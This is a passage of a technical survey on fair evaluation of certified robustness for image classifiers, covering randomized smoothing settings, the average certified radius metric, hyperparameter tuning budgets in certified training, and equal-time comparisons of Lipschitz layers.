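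Abstentions affect clean accuracy as well as certified accuracy. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a class needs 66 votes before the lower bound on its share passes one half. With 100,000 copies, 50.5% of the votes are enough. If the correct class gets 60% of the votes on an image, the classifier will usually abstain at N = 100 and answer correctly at N = 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues also have a procedure that predicts a class without certifying a radius, which takes less computation. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies of each image, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy with 100 copies was 65%, while their main table gives 67% for the same noise level. Before comparing the clean accuracies of two smoothed classifiers, a reader should check which procedure produced them and with how many copies. In many smoothing papers, "clean accuracy" is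 certified accuracy at radius zero.

### Which test images

Using 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image. At that speed, all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would have taken 64 days for a single noise level. They certified only 500 of these images, which takes about 15 hours, but certified the full CIFAR-10 test set.

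Certifying only a subset of the test images is legitimate, but the choice of subset becomes part of the protocol. Two papers that each certify 500 images may use different ones, and some images are easier to certify than others. A subset also has a larger sampling error than the full test set. The method of selection can matter even more. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if a program reads the files sorted by class, the first 500 cover only ten of the 1,000 classes. Authors should publish the indices of the images or the rule that selects them.

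The reported percentages sometimes indicate the size of the test subset. With 500 images, each image contributes 0.2 percentage points, so 49.3% cannot be a correctly rounded result from exactly 500 images.

### One noise level or the best of several

A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. Many papers therefore train and certify several networks with different noise levels and report the best result at each radius. The ImageNet summary by Cohen and colleagues lists certified accuracies of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. No single network achieves all four, since the 49% comes from a network with σ = 0.25 and a clean accuracy of 67%, and the 12% comes from one with σ = 1.0 and a clean accuracy of 44%.

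Sun and colleagues recommend this practice when N and α are fixed. They argue that a developer who needs robustness at a given radius would choose σ for that radius, and that papers on deterministic methods also train separately for each radius. This is a good argument as long as every method in the table gets the same treatment. Their CIFAR-10 results show the effect of treating one method differently. CAT-RS in the following table is a specialised training method for smoothed classifiers that adapts the training loss to how confidently the network classifies each image.

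| Radius | Gaussian training, best σ | CAT-RS, σ = 1.0 only | CAT-RS, best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 43.2% | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 37.2% | 58.8% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

At radius 0.5, the mixed comparison has Gaussian training ahead by 12.8 points. With the best noise level for both, CAT-RS leads by 8.8.

The number of noise levels must match too. The maximum over six values of σ can't be lower than the maximum over three of them, so a method can score higher by trying more values. Because the row combines results from several networks, each entry should be accompanied by the clean accuracy of the network that produced it.

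### Equal noise or equal clean accuracy

Many smoothing papers compare methods at the same noise level σ. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) object that two methods can have very different clean accuracies at the same σ. They argue that a user wants to know which method is most robust at the clean accuracy the application requires. They propose tuning σ until the clean accuracies match before comparing robustness.

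In the results of Sun and colleagues, the ranking of Gaussian training and MACER depends on whether networks are compared at equal σ or at equal clean accuracy. MACER is a training method designed to enlarge the certified radii directly. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Gaussian training certifies 36.5% at radius 0.5 and MACER 34.6%, but the Gaussian network has a clean accuracy of 51.5%, against 39.5% for MACER. A MACER network with σ = 0.5 beats that Gaussian network on both measures, with a clean accuracy of 64.7% and 49.5% certified at the same radius. Interpolating between the two MACER networks suggests that MACER would certify about 42% at a clean accuracy of 51.5%, roughly five points more than Gaussian training.

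The choice of noise distribution raises the same problem. For ℓ1 perturbations, the usual recommendation is uniform noise, which shifts each number in the image by a random amount between −λ and λ. The noisy copies fill a box with sides of length 2λ. Moving the box a distance d along one axis pushes a share d/(2λ) of its volume outside its old position, so under a perturbation of ℓ1 norm r, the winning class loses at most r/(2λ) of the votes. A class with share p keeps its majority if r is below λ(2p − 1). Uniform noise with standard deviation σ has λ = √3σ, which gives an ℓ1 radius of √3σ(2p − 1). Gaussian noise with the same σ gives an ℓ1 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), the same as in ℓ2.

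With σ = 0.5 and a true vote share of 90% for both, uniform noise gives a radius of 0.69 and Gaussian noise 0.64. If the uniform classifier needs σ = 0.45 to match the Gaussian one in clean accuracy, again with 90% of the votes, its radius drops to 0.62, below the Gaussian radius. Gaussian noise also gives the larger radius when both classifiers have σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 99%, at 1.16 compared with 0.85 for uniform noise.

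Nandi and colleagues avoid choosing between noise distributions by certifying with both and keeping the larger radius when the two classifiers agree on the class. On CIFAR-10, adding a uniform-noise certificate to a Gaussian one raised the mean ℓ1 radius from 0.742 to 0.783 and clean accuracy from 59.30% to 60.26%. The combination needs a second set of noisy copies, and the chance that at least one of the two certificates is false can be up to 2α. The guarantee is also weaker because one classifier may change its answer beyond the smaller radius, making the combined classifier abstain.

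They also question the advice of Cohen and colleagues to train and certify with the same noise. For a network they trained at σ = 1.0, certifying at 0.8 raised both clean accuracy (from 45.90% to 47.00%) and mean certified radius (from 0.492 to 0.531). For another network, trained at 0.25 with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, certifying at 0.30 raised the mean radius from 0.545 to 0.584 but lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 points. That gain of 0.039 required no retraining, and it is larger than the spread (0.529 to 0.564) among the six specialised methods that Sun and colleagues compare at σ = 0.25.

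### Average certified radius

The mean radius in these examples is the average certified radius (ACR), which assigns every misclassified image a radius of zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues list certified accuracy at radius steps of 0.25. Applying the trapezium rule to these values gives an area of 0.564, close to the reported ACR of 0.562.

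ACR is a convenient single number, and reporting it keeps authors from picking the radii at which their method looks best. Nandi and colleagues add that more noise does not automatically raise ACR, because it also causes more misclassifications, so ACR reflects both robustness and accuracy. This holds for Gaussian training, where ACR falls from 0.562 to 0.534 as σ goes from 0.5 to 1.0. But for CAT-RS, ACR gives very little weight to lost accuracy. It rises from 0.562 to 0.757 and 0.815 over noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, while clean accuracy drops from 76.3% to 62.3% and 43.2%.

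Sun and colleagues want the field to abandon average certified radius (ACR), partly because a classifier that ignores the image can have an arbitrarily large ACR. In a problem with K classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common class is right on at least 1/K of the test set. The vote on those images is unanimous at any noise level σ, so the classifier's ACR is at least (1/K)σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)), which grows without bound as the number of samples N increases.

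At a fixed σ, that growth is too slow to matter on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies per image, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38, and it would need more than 10¹⁷ copies to match the best result in their comparison, 0.844. But σ can be set to any value, and noise doesn't change a constant classifier's output. At σ = 2.5 and the usual 100,000 copies, its ACR is 0.95, with a clean accuracy of 10%.

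The number of samples, N, can also affect the ranking. Sun and colleagues consider a problem with two balanced classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. They compare a constant classifier, which is right on half the images with unanimous votes, with a classifier that is right on every image with 90% of the votes.

| N | Radius for a unanimous vote | ACR of the constant classifier (half of that) | Lower bound for a 90% vote | ACR of the rival | Higher ACR |
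|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Φ⁻¹(0.871) = 1.131 | 0.565 | 0.707 | 0.544 | constant |
| 100 | Φ⁻¹(0.933) = 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.775 | 0.756 | rival |
| 200 | Φ⁻¹(0.966) = 1.826 | 0.913 | 0.818 | 0.909 | constant |

The margins here are tiny, and the order would not flip twice if the vote shares were slightly different. The gap at larger N is more serious. The rival, which is always right, can never have an ACR above Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. At 100,000 copies it scores 1.26, while the constant classifier scores 1.91.

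A training method can raise ACR by pushing vote shares on easy images closer to 1 while ignoring hard images, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising the share from zero to 0.76, since shares below one half contribute nothing.

To test whether this explains recent progress, Sun and colleagues changed Gaussian training to discard images with low vote shares, sample easy images more often and search for noise that still made the network misclassify them. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, they discarded 42% of the training set and reached an ACR of 0.844, against 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the two methods are about level, given the variation between runs. On ImageNet, their simple method achieved 85% to 97% of the best improvement over Gaussian training.

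At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the gain in ACR comes from large radii. ACR rises from 0.562 to 0.760 and certified accuracy at radius 1.5 triples from 9.4% to 29.0%, but clean accuracy falls from 68.7% to 59.3% and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 falls from 57.6% to 54.8%. The added robustness at large radii is real, and Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress there, but ACR alone does not show the accuracy lost on clean inputs and at small radii.

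The survey suggests that many state-of-the-art claims rest on average certified radius (ACR). It covers 13 papers on general-purpose smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten claimed the state of the art, and eight of those reported ACR. Only one of the eight improved certified accuracy at every radius, so the other seven had only ACR to support the claim.

Sun and colleagues propose publishing the distribution of vote shares instead of ACR. For every p from 0.5 to 1, it gives the share of test images on which the model assigns the correct class to at least a fraction p of a large number of noisy copies. At equal σ, a model whose curve is higher everywhere is better under any N and α, but often no model has such a curve. At σ = 0.5, the model with the highest ACR is the worst of the seven they compare for vote shares below 0.75, and Gaussian training is the best up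 to about 0.65. To compare models with different σ, vote shares must first be converted to radii, because doubling σ doubles the radius for the same vote share.

ACR is still reasonable to report as an extra column. At equal σ, N and α, a model with higher certified accuracy at every radius also has a higher ACR. When the certified accuracy curves cross, the ACR ranking favours large radii, so a claim of superiority needs the curves themselves.

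### Repairs from curves and logs, and when the model is necessary

| Mismatch | Published curves or tables | Log with one entry per image | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timeout against short | no | yes, by counting only proofs that finished within the short limit | |
| Short timeout that should be longer | no | shows which images to run again | needed for those images |
| Incomplete against complete verification, or different verifiers | no | only if it records both | needed |
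| Large N against small | approximately | approximately, from the vote counts | |
| Small N that should be larger | no | no | needed |
| Different α | approximately, at large N | yes, from the vote counts | |
| Best of several noise levels against one | yes, if the paper lists every σ | yes | |
| Different test images | no | yes, for images that both papers certified | needed if there is little overlap |
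| Different clean accuracy | interpolation between listed noise levels | the same | needed for an exact match |
| ACR against certified accuracy | ACR from the curve, but not the reverse | yes | |

The conversion from a large N to a small one takes three steps. In an example from Sun and colleagues, their own CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 36.5% at radius 0.5, using 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. If a competitor used 100 copies and α = 0.01, the first step is to find the vote share needed to certify radius 0.5 with the competitor's settings, which is about 0.81. The second is to find the radius that the same share would certify with the original settings, which is about 0.86. The third is to read the published curve at 0.86, which gives the estimated accuracy at radius 0.5 with the competitor's settings. The table lists 33.9% at 0.75 and 31.1% at 1.0, and linear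 interpolation gives about 32.6%. Sun and colleagues obtain 31.6% from the full distribution of vote shares, so the estimate is off by about one percentage point in this case.

The information needed to go in the other direction is missing. With 100 copies, images with true vote shares of 0.999 and 0.99999 will both usually produce a unanimous vote and get the same radius, and no later calculation can tell them apart.

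Where the table lists the model as required, the released weights are usually enough, because changing the timeout, verifier, sample count or certification noise requires no training. However, if changing the certification noise alone cannot match clean accuracy, new networks must be trained at other noise levels.

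## Matching training budgets and tuning

Even when two papers use the same verifier and time limit, one network may have trained ten times longer than the other, or been tuned by trying a hundred hyperparameter settings instead of three. Hyperparameters are values, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training starts. Changing them can affect certified accuracy more than a new method does.

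### Settings that change the result

A longer training schedule alone can raise certified accuracy, as the CROWN-IBP results showed. But methods trained for the same number of epochs still differ in computing time. When Mao and colleagues trained each method for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP took about 3 hours, MTL-IBP about 10 and TAPS about 31.

The schedule within those epochs matters too. Certified training usually starts with a radius of zero and raises it gradually to the target, a phase called ramp-up. (Some papers call it warm-up, which in others means a few initial epochs on clean images.) Mao and colleagues gave all methods the same 80-epoch ramp-up at this radius, and their schedule largely follows the paper that introduced MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues later searched for the best length for each method separately. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the configurations they list have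 ramp-ups of 74 to 83 epochs for MTL-IBP and 104 to 108 for SABR. For Tiny ImageNet, the ramp-ups are 86 to 87 epochs for MTL-IBP and 25 to 44 for SABR. The shared schedule therefore seems to have suited MTL-IBP much better than SABR, although the search varied other settings at the same time, so these numbers don't isolate the schedule's effect.

Regularization is a penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely. One common form, the L1 penalty, adds the absolute size of the network's weights to the training loss. Mao and colleagues trained IBP with different strengths of this penalty and changed nothing else:

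| L1 strength | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.45% | 35.28% |
| 0.000001 | 55.99% | 34.36% |
| 0.000002 | 55.01% | – |
| 0.000005 | 54.11% | – |

At a radius of 2/255, results for the best and worst penalty strengths differ by 1.9 points. At 8/255, the weakest penalty tested lowers certified accuracy by 0.9 points. MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP at that radius is 0.47 points, about half the effect of this one setting.

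### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the network's signals over the current batch of training images. Mao and colleagues found two faults in how published implementations handle these statistics. One occurs when a batch is too large for GPU memory and the program splits it into parts and adds up their gradients. The faulty code computes the mean and variance separately for each part, which makes them noisier than the full batch's.

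The other fault affects training losses that combine clean and perturbed images. Some programs use the current batch's statistics for the clean images but running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss, so the two parts of the loss are computed on slightly different networks. According to Mao and colleagues, this prevents training on a mixture of the clean and the robust loss, so earlier work had to give the robust loss a weight of 1. After fixing the fault, they could tune this weight, and the best values at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 were 0.7 for SABR and 0.9 for MTL-IBP.

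The effects of better code and better tuning are hard to separate. For IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published certified accuracy is 93.10%. The new code reaches 93.18% with the same hyperparameters and 93.80% with further tuning. These results suggest that tuning accounts for nearly all of the gain, although the published figure is the best of three runs and each new figure comes from a single run.

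Mao and colleagues tested a smaller, five-layer network with hyperparameters tuned for the seven-layer one, using both their own code and the older code from MTL-IBP's inventors. (Their table does not name the dataset, but the accuracies fit MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3.) In the older code, IBP certifies 81.81% and MTL-IBP, the newer method, certifies 91.45%. In the new code, IBP is slightly ahead, with 92.88% against 92.49%. The older IBP run may have failed because its settings did not suit the smaller network, but someone who saw only the older code's results would have mistaken the gap for progress.

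Kaulen and colleagues are less convinced that the treatment of batch normalisation matters. They list several treatments in use and consider it unclear whether any makes a decisive difference. They kept the older treatments in their own experiments, and their results still exceeded most of those from the repaired code.

### One codebase for six methods

CTBench is the most thorough attempt to remove these differences for ℓ∞ training. It covers six certified training methods: IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and STAPS, which combines SABR's small boxes with TAPS. All six run in one codebase and train the same seven-layer convolutional network with the same optimiser for the same number of epochs. Fast bounds certify the easy images, and the complete verifier MN-BaB then runs for up to 1,000 seconds on each remaining image.

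Mao and colleagues tuned each method by grid search, training networks with combinations of values from a fixed list. The list had six or seven strengths for the L1 penalty, four weights for the robust loss, and a few settings specific to each method. They chose the configuration with the highest certified accuracy and treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues estimated that this search takes up to 250 trials.

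On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the tuned baselines removed most of the newer methods' advantage. TAPS has the highest certified accuracy in both sets of results, tied with MTL-IBP in the published one:

| | IBP certified | TAPS certified | IBP error | TAPS error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 93.10% | 93.62% | 6.90% | 6.38% | 0.52 |
| Mao and colleagues | 93.80% | 93.95% | 6.20% | 6.05% | 0.15 |

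Mao and colleagues report that the relative reduction in certified error (100% minus certified accuracy) fell from 8.15% (6.90/6.38 − 1) in the published results to 2.48% (6.20/6.05 − 1) in the new ones. These figures actually measure how much larger IBP's error is than that of TAPS. The reduction relative to IBP fell from 7.54% (0.52/6.90) to 2.42% (0.15/6.20). By either measure, TAPS lost more than two thirds of its advantage. On the 10,000 test images, its lead shrank from 52 images to 15.

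Percentages of a small error can make a difference look larger than it is, so for CIFAR-10 it is clearer to compare points of certified accuracy:

| Radius | Source | IBP | MTL-IBP | Lead of MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Published | 52.85% | 63.24% | 10.39 |
| 2/255 | Mao and colleagues | 55.99% | 64.41% | 8.42 |
| 8/255 | Published | 34.97% | 35.44% | 0.47 |
| 8/255 | Mao and colleagues | 35.28% | 35.41% | 0.13 |

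At 2/255, tuning and better code raised IBP's certified accuracy by 3.14 points and MTL-IBP's by 1.17, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank by 1.97 points to 8.42. The remaining lead is real, since it is many times larger than the variation between repeated runs. MTL-IBP also has much higher clean accuracy at this radius, 78.82% compared with 67.49%. At 8/255, its lead in certified accuracy has practically disappeared, but its clean accuracy is still 5.8 points higher than IBP's.

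Systematic tuning does not guarantee that a baseline reaches its potential. CROWN-IBP at 8/255 ended up at 32.59% in CTBench, below its published 33.38%.

### Why a single configuration misleads

Most certified training methods have a hyperparameter that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In MTL-IBP, it is the weight on the IBP loss when that loss is averaged with the loss on adversarial examples. A larger weight makes the network easier to certify but usually lowers its clean accuracy. A single reported network therefore shows only one point on this trade-off, and authors use different rules to choose that point.

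The two published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 rank differently depending on the tuning criterion. The method's inventors report 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, and Mao and colleagues report 78.82% and 64.41% in their benchmark. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the inventors tuned for the sum of the two accuracies, while Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone. The benchmark's network has the higher certified accuracy by 1.17 points, but the inventors' network has the higher sum, 143.35 against 143.23.

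CROWN-IBP has the same problem on a larger scale. Its certified accuracy rose from a published 53.97% to 57.11% in the benchmark, but its clean accuracy fell from 71.52% to 67.60%. A reader cannot tell from those two results alone whether the benchmark improved the method or only traded clean accuracy for certified accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare whole Pareto fronts. They search for the front of each method as follows:

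1. They set a wide range for every hyperparameter and do not start from published values. IBP has 12 hyperparameters to tune, CROWN-IBP 13, and SABR and MTL-IBP 14 each.
2. A program picks ten configurations at random and trains a network with each.
3. It measures each network's clean accuracy and certifies the test images with cheap bounds only. The resulting certified accuracy is a proxy for the one that complete verification would give.
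4. Statistical models predict both accuracies for untried configurations, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The program trains the configuration that it expects to extend the front the most, then updates the models.
5. The search ends after 100 trials. The researchers run it with three random seeds and merge the fronts, so every method gets 300 trials.
6. They remove near-duplicates from the merged front, certify the remaining networks with a complete verifier and draw the final front from those results.

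In step 4, the program measures the front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is an area. This area contains every pair of clean and certified accuracies that at least one configuration matches or beats on both measures. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. A second network with 70% clean and 64% certified accuracy adds 0.70 × 0.04 = 0.028. One with 75% clean and 59% certified accuracy adds nothing, because the first network beats it on both measures. To avoid wasting trials on extreme trade-offs, Kaulen and colleagues required at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with lower limits for the other benchmarks.

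The proxy in step 3 makes the search feasible, but it affects some methods more than others. SABR and MTL-IBP depend most on complete verification at 2/255, so the search may have discarded some of their better configurations, which could make their fronts too low.

### What the fronts show

The following table gives clean and certified accuracy, in that order, for the networks at the two ends of each front on CIFAR-10.

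| Method | 2/255, highest clean | 2/255, highest certified | 8/255, highest clean | 8/255, highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |

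At 2/255, even the MTL-IBP network with the lowest clean accuracy has higher clean and certified accuracy than every IBP network. The best certified accuracy for MTL-IBP is 8.62 points higher than the best for IBP, close to the 8.42-point difference in CTBench. Two independent tuning efforts in different codebases therefore produced similar leads for MTL-IBP.

The lead over CROWN-IBP has held up much less well, falling from 9.27 points in the published results to 7.30 in the benchmark and 3.67 here. The CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy also has 76.33% clean accuracy, and both figures are higher than in either earlier CROWN-IBP result. Part of the gain may come from a change of variant, since Kaulen and colleagues left out loss fusion, a shortcut that reduces the computation needed for the bounds.

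Kaulen and colleagues trace much of the improvement in IBP and CROWN-IBP to a feature that later papers had dropped. The original methods began with most of the weight on the clean loss and shifted it to the certified loss during ramp-up. When the search included these weights, devoting more of the training to the clean loss gave better trade-offs.

The fronts of SABR and MTL-IBP cross. In CTBench, MTL-IBP has higher clean and certified accuracy than SABR at 2/255. On the new fronts, MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but only by 0.12 points, well below the half point that Kaulen and colleagues require for a significant difference. SABR is stronger where clean accuracy matters more. One of its networks reaches 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, compared with 81.54% and 62.82% for one MTL-IBP network.

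At 8/255, the highest certified accuracies of all four methods lie within one point of each other. MTL-IBP's advantage in clean accuracy is also smaller than in the benchmark. At a certified accuracy of about 35.3%, an MTL-IBP network has 54.18% clean accuracy and an IBP network has 50.98%, a gap of 3.2 points instead of 5.8. Only IBP and CROWN-IBP have networks on these fronts with more than 60% clean accuracy. On MNIST at 0.3, a tuned IBP network reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, more than any method in CTBench, even though the verifier had only 300 seconds per image.

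The largest correction is to SABR's result on Tiny ImageNet. CTBench reported a certified accuracy of 20.96%, below CROWN-IBP, but SABR's best is now 28.86%. The difference probably comes from how the two searches set SABR's main hyperparameter, the size of its small box relative to the full perturbation region. Mao and colleagues kept the published ratio of 0.4 here, and their procedure allowed only for raising it. Kaulen and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 0.5 and reached 28.86% with a ratio of about 0.002, which was outside the earlier search's range, so more trials would not have found it.

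When the best value in a search is at the edge of the range, a value outside the range might work better. For MTL-IBP on Tiny ImageNet, the best share of the IBP loss in CTBench was 0.05, the largest value on its list. The later search used a wider range, which improved the result from 27.73% to 30.67%, but its best share was about 0.001, the smallest value allowed. An even smaller share might do better.

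The number of trials can also change a ranking. Kaulen and colleagues list the hypervolume at several stages of the search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP is ahead of CROWN-IBP after 10 trials per seed (0.152 against 0.143) but behind it after 20 (0.176 against 0.181) and after 100 (0.203 against 0.207). These values are based on bounds that take little compute, and the gap after 100 trials is small.

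### Tuning on the test set

Both studies chose hyperparameters based on results on the same images they used for the final evaluation. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice common in certified training and "clearly problematic", but followed it in their main experiments to remain comparable with earlier work. The best of 300 configurations ranks first partly because it happens to suit these test images, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

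To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training images set aside only for choosing hyperparameters. They then certified the chosen networks on the test set. The fronts from this search were worse than the test-tuned ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

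This experiment probably overstates the effect. Holding out 20% of the training set leaves 40,000 images instead of 50,000, and Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the chosen configurations on the full set. If they did not, the validation-tuned networks were trained on less data, which would lower their accuracy even if tuning on the test set had no effect. A cleaner experiment would choose the configuration on the validation images, retrain it on all 50,000 images, and certify the resulting network once on the test set.

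If every method gets the same number of trials, tuning on the test set inflates all their results by a similar amount, so it distorts the ranking less than the numbers themselves. It causes more error when a method tuned with 300 trials on the test set is compared with a quoted baseline that had only ten trials. This may account for some of the improvement that Kaulen and colleagues report over published results, although a lucky fit to the test images can hardly explain gains as large as SABR's eight points on Tiny ImageNet.

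### Equal training time for Lipschitz networks

Training Lipschitz networks for the same number of epochs would equalise computation even less well, because their layers differ so much in speed. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of building convolutional layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It fixed the training time instead of the number of epochs, at 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor. All networks had the same basic architecture, in four sizes, and used the same loss function and optimiser.

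The *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) lists the number of epochs that fit into two hours on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100:

| Layer type | 1.6 million parameters | 25 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 837 | 367 | 83 |
| BCOP | 127 | 94 | 24 |
| Cayley | 356 | 70 | 17 |
| CPL | 836 | 522 | 194 |
| LOT | 222 | 11 | – |
| SLL | 735 | 353 | 79 |
| SOC | 371 | 201 | 77 |

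A CPL network with 25 million parameters can train for 522 epochs in the time a LOT network of the same size trains for 11. At every training step, LOT makes many matrices orthogonal, using ten rounds of matrix multiplication for each, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of channels. CPL needs only two ordinary convolutions and a quick estimate of the layer's Lipschitz constant.

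The appendix ranks 27 CIFAR-10 networks by certified accuracy. The second-smallest LOT network comes fifth, but the next larger one comes second to last, presumably because it trained for so few epochs in the time allowed. A comparison that tested LOT at only one size could have placed it near the top or near the bottom, depending on the size.

The ranking of methods also changes when training time is equal. At a radius of 36/255, the published certified accuracies are 65.8% for SLL, 64.4% for both CPL and LOT, 64.0% for AOL and 61.9% for SOC. In the equal-time ranking, SOC networks come first and second, CPL networks third and fourth, the best SLL network ninth and the best AOL network thirteenth. Model size explains some of the change, since the published SLL and CPL networks had 236 million parameters and the published SOC network only 24 million.

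Methods may rank differently under different training time budgets. Increasing training time from 2 hours to 24 would give the 25-million-parameter LOT network about 130 epochs instead of 11, which should help it considerably. The CPL network of the same size would go from 522 epochs to more than 6,000 and probably gain much less. A comparison at equal training time should therefore state the number of hours and the processor.

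Prach and colleagues also matched the tuning effort. For each combination of layer type, size and dataset, they tried 16 random pairs of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), or 12 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They chose the pair with the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on a validation set of 10% of the training images, so they did not tune on the test set. But they tuned only with two-hour runs and reused the settings for the longer ones, which may hurt the results of layers that need different settings for long training.

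The loss function came from the AOL paper, and Prach is one of AOL's inventors. This could have favoured AOL, but the results give no sign of it.

### Which budget to make equal

**Equal compute** is the right comparison for someone who has one day on one graphics processor and wants the most robust network. It accounts for the extra time a slow method takes, which a comparison by epochs hides. However, the results also depend on the implementation, so faster code for LOT could change its rank without any change to the method. Training time also leaves out certification, which takes almost no time for a Lipschitz network but can take longer than training for an MTL-IBP network.

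**Equal tuning effort** is the better rule for testing whether a new training idea improves on an old one, because it removes the advantage that authors give their own method by working on it for months. But effort is hard to define. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which took 96 hours for IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. In 318 hours, IBP could have had about 1,000 trials. An equal number of trials also slightly disadvantages methods with more hyperparameters. The choice of hyperparameter ranges can matter more than the number of trials or hours, as SABR's box size showed.

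Using the same setup for every method can also exclude a method entirely. Prach and colleagues left out a design called Sandwich because its training signal nearly vanished in the layers closest to the input. This shows that Sandwich fits their architecture poorly, but it may well train properly in the networks its inventors used.

**Comparing each method at its published best** requires no new training runs and shows the highest results anyone has reported. It is a useful test for a new method, because one that scores below a competitor's published result under the same certification procedure has not set a new state of the art. Beating that result is much weaker evidence that the new method is better, because old baselines usually improve when retuned.

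A comparison that supports a research claim should mainly equalize tuning effort and report training hours in a separate column. The search should include each baseline's published configuration as one of its trials, so that it is unlikely to end up far below the published result. Kaulen and colleagues deliberately left out known configurations to show that their search works without them. On MNIST, their selected CROWN-IBP network has 97.94% clean and 93.25% certified accuracy, while the one in CTBench has 98.48% and 93.90%. Their shorter time limit may explain part of the difference in certified accuracy, but not the lower clean accuracy.

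A claim is strongest when it holds under more than one rule. MTL-IBP leads IBP at 2/255 by 10.39 points with published results, 8.42 with grid search and 8.62 with the larger search. None of these studies tested the two at equal compute, where IBP could train about three times longer. The extra training would probably not close the gap, since CROWN-IBP gained only three points at 8/255 from a schedule more than twelve times as long.

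### What to do with a small budget

Many groups lack the compute for a full search. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 237 hours on an H100 graphics processor to find the front of MTL-IBP, and complete verification took several times longer. On Tiny ImageNet, the search alone took almost 1,600 hours. Several options that need less compute still give a fair comparison.

- **Start from released networks.** Mao and colleagues published their code and trained models. Someone with a new ℓ∞ method can train only that method in the same codebase and network, tune it over a list of similar length and certify all models with one verifier.
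- **Vary the trade-off hyperparameter alone.** Kaulen and colleagues took the published settings for MTL-IBP and changed only the share of the IBP loss, over 20 values. At 8/255 this front was about as good as the one from their full search, and at 2/255 it was somewhat worse in places. On the hardware of Mao and colleagues, 20 such networks would take about 200 hours to train at 2/255. The approach requires a good published configuration to start from.
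- **Shorten verification before cutting trials.** Kaulen and colleagues found that lower time limits changed the fronts less than fewer trials did. With 20 trials per seed, the hypervolume on CIFAR-10 reached 93% to 97% of its final value at 2/255, but only 87% to 91% at 8/255.
- **Spend the remaining trials on the strongest old baseline.** If only one competitor can get a proper search, it should be the one whose improvement would do most damage to the claim. At 2/255, a better-tuned CROWN-IBP removed more than half of MTL-IBP's published lead over it.
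- **Choose a benchmark that can separate the methods.** At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.3 on MNIST, well-tuned methods are so close together that a small study is unlikely to find a convincing difference. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 leaves more room.

Researchers should also count every configuration of their own method that they tried during development, including those tried before the formal comparison began. If they tried 80 configurations of a new method informally and the baseline gets 16, tuning is unequal even if the final search gives each method 16 trials. If the baseline cannot also get 80 trials, they should report both counts and limit their claim accordingly, for example to "higher certified accuracy than IBP after 160 epochs, with 80 configurations tried for our method and 16 for IBP".

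## Accounting for pretrained backbones, extra data and model size

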